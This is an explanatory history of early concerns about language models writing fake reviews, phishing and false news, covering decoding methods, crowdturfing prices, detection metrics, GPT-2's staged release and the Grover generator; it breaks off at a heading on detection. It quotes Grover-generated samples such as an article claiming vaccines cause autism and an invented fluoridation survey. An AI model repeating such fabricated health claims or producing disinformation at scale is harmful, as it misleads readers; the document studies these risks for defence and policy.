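# Fake news, fake reviews and phishing written by language models: the early misuse concerns and what came of them

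## Language models and the trade in deceptive text before 2019

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can write by sampling from them. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used language models to write product reviews, news articles and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up data or clicking a harmful link. Readers often thought people had written them. The researchers feared that scammers and propagandists would soon do the same, but disagreed about how much harm would follow and whether to publish the strongest models. Fake reviews, phishing and false news were already thriving businesses, and people wrote or copied most of the text by hand. How much language models could add depended on the cost of that labor.

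### How a language model writes

The unit a language model reads and writes is the token: a word, part of a word or, in some older models, a single character. For any run of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

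The vertical bar means "given". The program writes text by computing the probabilities for the next token, picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Picking the token by a random draw is called sampling.

Choosing the most probable continuation works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had announced that February. Given the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes, the program soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. When they instead sampled at random according to the model's probabilities, the story turned into gibberish. They traced this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together chosen too often.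 One odd word can then spoil what follows because, as *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) points out, the model was never trained on such mistakes.

Hence the methods for controlling the draw. Suppose that after "The soup was" a model has only five words to choose from (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
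|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| hot | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 |
| salty | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature is a number T by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely words, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At 0.5, the program almost never picks "purple", but it also picks "salty" much less often, even though that is a sensible word for soup. A low temperature usually improves the text but makes it less varied.

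Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* used k = 10, and OpenAI used k = 40 for GPT-2's prompted samples, according to *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020). No single k suits every context. In the table, k = 2 excludes two sensible words. After "Thank you very", a model might give "much" a probability of 0.97, but k = 2 still keeps the second most probable word.

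Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, to get round this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so there are fewer candidates when the model is more certain. For example, it keeps four words after "The soup was" but only one after "Thank you very". It came out best in their tests, which scored quality and diversity together. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* also favoured it for stories, although the vivid stories it produced wandered off the subject. Top-k stories ranged from on-topic and dull to unintelligible. Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens became common practice well before anyone could explain why it worked. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explained part of this in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that a cut below some probability threshold can guarantee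 that every token drawn has a non-zero true probability.

Language models changed a good deal between the first misuse experiments and 2019. The early ones were mostly recurrent neural networks, which read a text one step at a time and keep a running memory of what came before. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, trained one on Yelp reviews, character by character. At each step the training program compared the network's prediction with the actual next character and adjusted the network to reduce the error. Working in characters reduced the computation needed, since English has far fewer characters than words. Such networks did poorly on long texts, but Yao and colleagues relied on reviews being short and confined to a few topics. GPT-2 was a transformer, a network that can use any earlier part of the text within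 its range directly, without a running memory. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. After this general "pretraining", the same model could continue a news story or a fantasy tale, depending on the user's opening words. Its output was still erratic. On familiar topics about half the samples were reasonable, and some described fires burning under water. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, gives closer control. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, for example, and it could then write a review for a given star rating and product category.

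### Deceptive text made by hand

The trade in fake reviews is part of a larger business that Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Serf and Turf*, named "crowdturfing". The word combines "crowdsourcing" and "astroturfing", which means disguising a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous grassroots movement. A customer pays an agent, who splits the campaign into small tasks, such as posting one favourable restaurant review. Workers send back a link or screenshot as proof that they have done a task, and the agent pays them once the customer is satisfied. Wang and colleagues collected the records of the two largest crowdturfing websites in China, Zhubajie and Sandaha. The average price per task ranged from $0.13 to $0.70 in the most common kinds of campaign. Customers had spent about $3.0 million on Zhubajie since 2006 and $161,000 on Sandaha since 2010, and each site kept a fifth. Reviews were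 probably a small part of the business. *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces* (2014) cites a finding that 56% of malicious crowdsourced tasks targeted social networks and another 33% targeted search engines.

A convincing review cost more than a forum comment. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, bought 400 fake reviews of Chicago hotels for $1 each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The reviews averaged 116 words and took eight minutes each to write, or about 54 hours in total, and collecting them took two weeks. Yao and colleagues cite prices of $1 to $10 for a Yelp review, and they found an average asking price of $19.60 in a sample of 20 advertisements on a forum for search-engine manipulators. A restaurant owner might pay that, since one extra star on Yelp can raise revenue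 by 5–9%. In their account, the trade was limited by the need to pay for every review and by paid workers' tendency to post all at once, which exposes the campaign. A program can write reviews without a fee for each one and space out the posts.

The cost of phishing depends on how much work goes into each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly changes with the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Bulk phishing is scalable because everyone gets the same message, while spear phishing is targeted because each message is tailored to one person. Cisco's *Email Attacks* (2011) gives sample figures for both. A bulk campaign of a million messages costs $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per message, and catches eight victims. A spear-phishing campaign of 1,000 messages costs $10,000, or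 $10 per message, and catches two victims, but each is worth 40 times as much to the criminal. These are estimates from a company that sells email security, and the $10 covers address lists, malware, fake websites and research on the targets as well as the writing.

*Hack for Hire* reports prices for attacks on a single person. Its researchers posed as customers and approached 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. Only five made any attempt. The attackers sent an average of ten messages over 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government office or an acquaintance of the victim. Contracts typically cost $100 to $400. Most of the services that personalised their messages first asked the customer for details such as an associate's name. A program that wrote personal messages could save some of that labour but would still need the details.

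*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives two purposes for false news, advertising revenue and propaganda. The best-known case of false news published for advertising revenue is Veles, a town of 45,000 people in Macedonia that produced false stories for American readers during the 2016 election. Three site operators interviewed there for *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* (Hughes and Waismel-Manor, 2021) said they had earned about €1,000 a month on the side, in a town where the average net wage was $380. Most people in the business spoke little English and hardly needed it, because they copied their articles from American sites. A young man in Veles described the routine to the BBC (*The city getting rich from fake news*) as copying and pasting an article, adding a catchy headline and paying Facebook to show the result to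 Trump supporters. The operators spent their money on advertisements, a $99-a-month service that tracks which stories are spreading, and a local marketing course, and spent almost nothing on text.

OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites*, a joint investigation by several newsrooms, instead concluded that a Macedonian media lawyer had launched the town's political news industry and had employed American and British writers. Hughes and Waismel-Manor found nothing to contradict this, though their own interviews mostly supported the older account. If the investigators are right, at least one operator thought it was worth paying native English speakers to write.

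Marat Burkhard, who spent two months at the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the quota was 135 comments in a 12-hour shift, each at least 200 characters long. Burkhard worked two days on and two off for 45,000 rubles a month, which comes to about five minutes and 35 to 40 US cents a comment, well within the range of Chinese crowdturfing prices. Another former employee gave TIME the same salary, and a third told RFE/RL of about 120 comments a shift. Burkhard said that staff who could write in foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more, over 40% above Burkhard's own salary. In *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, a press release of February 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice described prosecutors' allegations that the agency had hundreds of employees, a budget of millions of dollars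 a year, and more than 80 people assigned to its American project in July 2016. Burkhard, whose team worked on Russian town forums, doubted that real people read any of the comments there.

### Measuring fluency and detection

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave each actual token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity on human text means better prediction. GPT-2 scored 18.34 on WikiText-2, a standard test built from Wikipedia articles, where the previous record was 39.14.

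Holtzman and colleagues found that top-k sampling and searching for the most probable text both produced text with lower perplexity than human writing, while unrestricted sampling produced text with higher perplexity. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't mean that generated text is better. People do not keep choosing the most likely next word, and a detector can exploit this difference.

Detection has its own measures, all of which come from counting right and wrong verdicts. Ott and colleagues asked three students to sort 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The published percentages for the second student correspond to these counts:

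| | Judged fake | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| 80 fake reviews | 15 | 65 |
| 80 real reviews | 4 | 76 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right, here 91 of 160, or 57%. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that were right, here 15 of 19, or 79%. Recall is the share of fakes that the student caught, here 15 of 80, or 19%. The false positive rate is the share of real reviews that the student wrongly judged fake, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The same measures apply to spotting machine-written text, with machine-written texts counted as the fakes and human-written texts as the real reviews. The three students' accuracy ranged from 53% to 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A program that Ott and colleagues trained on word sequences and psychological word categories reached nearly 90%.

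Precision also depends on how common the fakes are. On a site where one review in twenty is fake, the same student, with the same error rates, would flag about 9 fakes and 48 genuine reviews in every thousand, and only one flag in six would be right. Herley (2012) remarks in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that false positives make many promising detection technologies unworkable. Herley adds that swindlers have the same problem with people who take up their time and never pay.

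Many detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging it as machine-written. A looser cut-off catches more machine-written text but also wrongly flags more human text. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector misses machine-written text and wrongly flags human text at the same rate. At an equal error rate of 10%, the detector misses one machine-written text in ten and wrongly flags one human text in ten.

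### Threat modelling

Researchers on machine-written text borrowed threat modelling from security engineers, who ask who might attack, with what means and to what end before they build a defence. Yao and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants fake reviews that nobody can tell from real ones, has real reviews to train on, knows the kind of business being reviewed and can buy or rent enough computing power. They considered only the text of a review and left out everything else, such as the reviewer's history, the posting date and the IP address. A review site can check all of those, so it may still catch a review that fools readers in an experiment.

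Zellers and colleagues described false news as a game between two players, an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants stories that spread or persuade and that look real to both readers and the verifier, who has to sort real stories from fake ones. The verifier can study any amount of real news but only a few fakes from any one adversary. A social media platform is in the same position, since it can learn from the stories of an account it has blocked but has little evidence about a new one.

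Neither model includes a budget for the whole attack. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that criminals who prey on ordinary internet users must make a profit on average, and that many technically possible attacks are never profitable. These criminals have reason to use a language model only if it lowers a significant cost or brings in more victims. A propaganda office pursuing a state's aims with a rich patron's money is under less pressure to break even.

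By 2019, people had responded to the prospect of cheap machine-written text in three ways. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, citing the danger that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Zellers and colleagues argued for publishing Grover, their fake news generator, because it was also the best detector of its own output. Others doubted that cheaper text would change much, since deceivers had seldom had trouble getting text written.

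## The case for withholding models: GPT-2 and its staged release

The argument for withholding GPT-2 appeared a year before the model did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the conclusions of a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included three from OpenAI and others from universities, think tanks, a security firm and a digital rights group.

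Brundage and colleagues reasoned that skilled people are expensive, so an attacker usually has to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. They expected AI to ease that choice, because AI systems are often both "efficient" and "scalable". An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. A scalable one can do the task many more times if it is copied or given more computing power.

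Spear phishing was one of the paper's main examples. The attacker has to pick a valuable target, identify the target's friends and colleagues, and write a message that one of them might have sent. If a program could do part of the research and writing, more people could attempt such attacks, existing attackers could attempt many more, and people who had never been worth targeting would become so. Attackers might not even need to speak the victim's language. The paper applied the same reasoning to propaganda. Programs could write and publish false news stories, as they often already did with routine financial and sports reports. Even if political bots only reduced trust in what people read online, that would help authoritarian governments and movements that do well when trust is low.

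Defenders would need time to prepare, but they had little because many AI researchers published their code with their papers, and others reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results. Their precedent was computer security, where people who discover a serious flaw keep it quiet until the software's developers have had a chance to fix it. They suggested exploring risk assessments before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and "central access", in which customers use a model through a provider's service without receiving the model itself. They posed these ideas as questions, stressed the benefits of openness, and warned against using safety as an excuse when the real motive was commercial.

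The comparison with computer security is imperfect because no fix can stop readers from believing a fluent lie. Once users have installed the fix for a software flaw, knowing about the flaw is of almost no use to an attacker. Defenders can use a delay to build detectors, warn the public and tighten the checks on new accounts, but these measures only reduce the damage.

### The announcement of February 2019

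Brundage had joined OpenAI by the time it announced GPT-2 and was "heavily involved" in the release decision, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching group fast.ai. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had also co-written the 2018 report, helped write the announcement.

OpenAI listed four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It argued that such models, along with similar advances in images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) reports a prediction by Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, that the technology would be mature enough to be used for disinformation or propaganda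 in "one or two years". The article also describes a trial of the full model. GPT-2 was given half a sentence about Russia declaring war because of something Donald Trump did by accident, and it made up a plausible news report about a stray missile. Much of the time, though, it produced "superficially coherent gibberish" or text that looked copied from news sites.

OpenAI published a paper along with the smallest of its four GPT-2 models and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also accepted that nobody could control the underlying research without slowing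 down AI as a whole.

There was little evidence for the four warnings. In *Import AI 375*, a retrospective written after moving to the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2024) concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments to justify each one. A study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones helped ground the discussion, but nothing comparable supported the warning about impersonation.

### Four releases in nine months

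OpenAI eventually published all four models, in order of size. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them.)

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far and a template agreement for sharing models |
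| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector and an updated report |

In this approach, called staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, starting with the smallest version, and studies misuse between steps. OpenAI seems to have settled on it partway through GPT-2's release. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term in its May update, along with a plan to share the two largest models privately with AI and security researchers.

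The May update also explained the second step, the release of the 355-million-parameter model. This model was riskier than the smallest one, but it was harder to get coherent text from it than from the full model, and many other groups could already train something similar. OpenAI said it also considered how much human help each model needed, how soon others might publish their own, what uses had turned up so far and the demand for harmless uses. It remained uncertain about several of these factors.

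Four universities and institutes then became OpenAI's partners. Cornell studied whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily its text could be detected after fine-tuning. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that a partner either signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model or got a secure interface for drawing samples from it. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and every extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, an approach similar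 to that of some genetics databases.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version that month and said it would probably release the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or some misuse changed its mind. Neither did, and it released the full model in November. Readers in Cornell's study had found that model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Although other organisations had released larger models in the meantime, OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from.

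A developer that judges each release only by how little it adds to the one before may never find a reason to stop, even though several small steps can add up to a large one. With GPT-2 this problem had no practical effect, because other models were already in circulation.

### Watching for misuse

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs that anyone was putting GPT-2 to bad use. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence, and built some proofs of concept themselves. Solaiman and colleagues sort the possible attackers into three tiers:

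| Tier | Who they are | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources | Some talk of misuse, with little grasp of the technology |
| Moderately skilled | People who can program and could build, say, a spam tool | Programs connecting GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, but no clear sharing of malicious code |
| Advanced persistent threats | Skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state agencies | Very little, since such groups are hard to observe |

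The forum talk had declined by mid-May. A few people had announced explicit plans, but none seemed to have the skill or resources to carry them out. By November some had discussed GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, though OpenAI found no sign that they had started writing the code. One obstacle was that GPT-2 still could not reliably write convincing template messages unless a person checked them.

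In its November post, OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of all threats. Its method had severe limits. OpenAI treated public discussion as an early sign of private work, which is reasonable for hobbyists and forum trolls, who tend to boast and ask for help, but a spammer with a working tool has every reason to keep quiet. Anyone who downloaded one of the published models could also run it on their own computer, and OpenAI had no record of the text it produced.

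The evidence on misuse was weakest for advanced groups, which Solaiman and colleagues thought were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They admitted that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking these groups and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to do so. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what the results were. The finding of no misuse therefore covers mainly the two less advanced tiers, which they also expected a staged release to affect most.

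### Publicity

Some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement on condition that they hold their stories until a set time. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* acknowledges that this is ordinary practice, but it led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web suggested that a fair headline would have said OpenAI had improved a machine learning model for generating text. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had itself adopted a staged release for the fake news generator Grover.

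Clark replied that the field would one day have to handle far more dangerous research and would need examples to learn from, so somebody had to create them if there weren't any. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't explain why the experiment needed such alarming publicity. OpenAI may well have been sincere and also have enjoyed the attention. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk of misuse on the forums to February's press coverage, so some would-be abusers got the idea from the warning itself.

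Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, an association of AI companies and other organisations, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details matter in such decisions. He had co-written the 2018 report and OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, so he was not quite an outsider.

### Replication by students

Withholding a model helps only until others can build it, and students soon tried to replicate GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 in about a week on Google's specialised chips, and planned to publish it. Leahy decided not to after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI.

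The replica was much weaker than the original. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, Leahy reports a perplexity of 43.79 on WikiText-2, against 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 8.63. Leahy had matched OpenAI's hardware but not all the details of its training, and guessed that the replica was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. Leahy still withheld it, because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because publishing it would have undercut the argument for restraint. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the decision as an attempt to help establish norms for responsible release.

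Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came to the opposite conclusion. In August 2019 they published a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they took the published code for Grover, changed its training goal to match GPT-2's and collected their own set of web pages by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the work being hard, and that if two beginners could do it, so could an overwhelming number of other people. They also argued that defenders needed the model to detect its output. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research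 on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

Leahy's failure to match GPT-2 suggests that replication took more than hardware and a published description. Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded with the help of another laboratory's code, so the difficulty depended on what others in the field chose to publish. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for work that others could replicate so easily, but that it might be valuable as a precedent.

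### What the delay bought

OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, but the public had a comparable one after about six, when OpenGPT-2 appeared. During the nine months, OpenAI and its partners produced studies of readers, extremist uses and detection, and a legal agreement that other laboratories could copy. Several developers also became more cautious. Grover's developers held back its largest version at first, partly because of OpenAI's argument, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than models already public. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, kept some of its models private. Some of the research would have happened without the delay, and Cohen's complaint implies that it might have gone faster.

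Whether the delay prevented any harm is much harder to say. Little misuse was seen in 2019, which is what one would expect if withholding had worked, but also if GPT-2 was too erratic to be worth a criminal's effort or if the misuse happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. Later events suggest the model was too weak. According to Clark's retrospective, people did eventually use AI in all four of the ways OpenAI had listed, but mostly with far better systems released much later. The full GPT-2 was free to download from November 2019, and if many people had been waiting to misuse it, the misuse should have started then. Publishing everything in February 2019 would therefore probably have done little damage, though this can't be tested, and OpenAI didn't know in advance how weak its model would prove to be.

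Clark also suspects that the delay backfired by provoking people into building their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. There is some support for this in the case of Gokaslan and colleagues, who said they replicated the largest model because it was unavailable. But a wish to prove a point hardly explains Nvidia's much larger model, or the groups that replicated GPT-2 without publishing it. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were close to similar systems, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far the replications had got, so it could only guess how much time a delay would gain.

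Over a longer period, falling costs would have defeated the policy anyway. Clark doubles a public estimate to get a training cost of $100,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, and estimates that the same training cost no more than $500 in 2024. Clark thinks nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

### From withholding to monitored access

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI used something close to the "central access" that Brundage and colleagues had proposed. In June 2020 it began offering the 175-billion-parameter model through an API, which lets a customer's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get text back without receiving a copy of the model. Toby Shevlane studied both GPT-2's staged release and a later access platform in an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work.

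This arrangement solves two of the problems of 2019. OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it can close a customer's account. It can also read customers' prompts instead of inferring people's intentions from forum posts. Since 2024 it has published reports on accounts it banned, including some that belonged to state-linked hackers and covert influence operations, groups it could find out almost nothing about in 2019. But the reports cover only customers OpenAI caught on its own service, and OpenAI decides what to publish.

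Monitored access also made the technology much easier to use, which brought in many more users. Solaiman and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that people would want a public interface for producing text in bulk, and that it could let people without technical skills misuse the technology. They compared it to an app for making fake videos and to a simple tool for knocking websites offline. Clark came to much the same view in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had imagined attackers as capable as itself, when few such organisations existed, and that misuse spread only once there were very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.

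In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked how central access could last once more people could build such tools themselves. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have made that question urgent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on an index of benchmarks and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

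Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, according to a timeline in Lambert (2026, in *Open Language Models*). Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI (Wikipedia, *Connor Leahy*), which Lambert lists among the groups that publish their training data and code as well as their models.

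Open models trail the best models by a few months, but that hardly matters for fake reviews, phishing messages and false news. Writing them does not take the best model, and the open models of 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld. Someone whose account OpenAI has closed can download an open model and continue unmonitored. The provider can still make deception less convenient, and it may learn something about the deceivers who keep using its service.

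A delay of a few months can matter more when defenders have something specific to fix. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 technology companies access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of ways to break into operating systems and web browsers. Those companies could use the time to repair their software. The student newspaper RubicOnline compared Anthropic's warnings with OpenAI's about GPT-2, but in 2019 defenders had no such repair to make.

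## The case for publishing models: Grover as writer and detector of fake news

Three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a program for writing fake news and argued that publishing it was the safer course. They named it Grover, short for "Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records". They thought propagandists would acquire such programs whatever researchers did, and they wanted to learn how to detect the output before there was much of it. "We have to be one step ahead of potential misuse," Yejin Choi, a professor on the project, told the technology site GeekWire.

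The group played both sides of their game between an adversary and a verifier. They built the strongest adversary they could, a generator of whole news articles, and then trained several verifiers to tell its articles from real ones. They expected an arms race, with better detection driving adversaries to build better generators. Their verifiers checked only whether a machine had written an article, not whether it was true.

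### Writing an article from its headline

GPT-2 continues whatever text its user types in, which is a clumsy way to order propaganda. Somebody has to write the opening, and the model can only go forwards from there. Grover instead handles an article as five fields: the domain (the website, which largely sets the style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. It models their joint distribution,

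P(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

which assigns a probability to every combination of the five. A propagandist who has chosen a website, a date and a headline wants a draw from P(body | domain, date, headline).

A model that always generated the fields in one order, from domain to body, would struggle to write the body of an article with no named author, or to choose an author to suit a finished body, because it would have to add up probabilities over every possible name. Five fields can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on a smaller set. For each training article, their program split the fields at random into two groups, kept a standard order within each group, and trained Grover to predict the first group and then the second. Five fields allow only 2⁵ = 32 such splits. The program also left out each field 10% of the time, and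 everything but the body 35% of the time, so that Grover learned to work from incomplete information.

To generate a missing field, the user supplies the known fields and a marker that opens the missing one, then samples until the model produces the closing marker. In one example, the researchers gave Grover the domain wired.com, a date in May 2019 and the headline "New Research Shows that Vaccines Cause Autism". It wrote a body that credited the finding to the University of California, Davis. From that it produced an author, "Justin Furillo", and finally a slicker headline, "Vaccines Might Be a Bigger Threat to Your Child's Future Than You Realized".

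No suitable collection of news articles existed, so the group built RealNews, which contains 120 gigabytes of articles from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. The articles came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The group trained Grover on articles from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019. Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and came in three sizes: Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). Collecting the data cost $10,000 in cloud computing. Training Grover-Mega took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips and cost about $25,000 at 30 cents per core-hour.

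Grover-Mega reached a perplexity of 8.7 on the bodies of the test articles when given the articles' other fields. Those fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the two smaller Grovers beat GPT-2 models of the same size by more than five points. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues asked, "Isn't that obvious?", since Grover had trained on news and GPT-2 on all kinds of web pages.

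### How readers rated the articles

The group then tested Grover-Mega's articles on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took real articles from mainstream outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian*, and from five sites they classed as propaganda, including Infowars and Natural News. Grover wrote new versions from the same metadata, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, and for propaganda it rewrote the headline too. This produced four sets of 100 articles. Three workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on its style, whether it made sense and its overall trustworthiness.

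Readers gave human-written propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News an average trustworthiness score of 2.19, and Grover's versions 2.42, a statistically significant difference. For ordinary news, they rated Grover's articles as less trustworthy than those written by journalists at outlets such as Reuters.

The question about trustworthiness was "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?", and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that it emphasises style. The NeurIPS reviewer suspected that it measured little besides style. If a person rewrote propaganda in the style of the *New York Times*, its score would probably rise too, and propaganda sites may avoid that style because their readers don't expect it. Grover had learned to write from thousands of news sites, so its propaganda could have picked up some of their sober style. The same reviewer objected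 to the choice of sites, which mixed outlets known for misinformation with others that merely had strong political leanings, all of them on the right.

One pair of articles in the paper's appendix fits the reviewer's reading. Natural News had published an attack on water fluoridation, and raters scored its trustworthiness at 1.7. Grover's version, in the style of the *Huffington Post*, opens by calling fluoride a "gold standard" of tooth care that studies have found safe, then cites an invented government survey in which fluoridation increased tooth decay. It sounds more respectable than the original, but a campaigner against fluoride would have to rewrite the opening. The group did check whether Grover's articles followed the instructions it was given. On the same three-point scale, raters scored the match between headline and body at 2.85 for human propaganda and 2.64 for Grover's.

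GeekWire had a similar experience when it asked the public demonstration for an article headed "Microsoft reportedly in talks to purchase Nintendo", and it called the result "eerily realistic". The article had share prices, unnamed sources and a price of $60 billion, followed by an "update" in which one side offered $30 billion and the other wanted at least $100 billion. It could pass as real at a glance, but anyone planning to publish it would have needed to edit it.

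### Setting Grover to catch Grover

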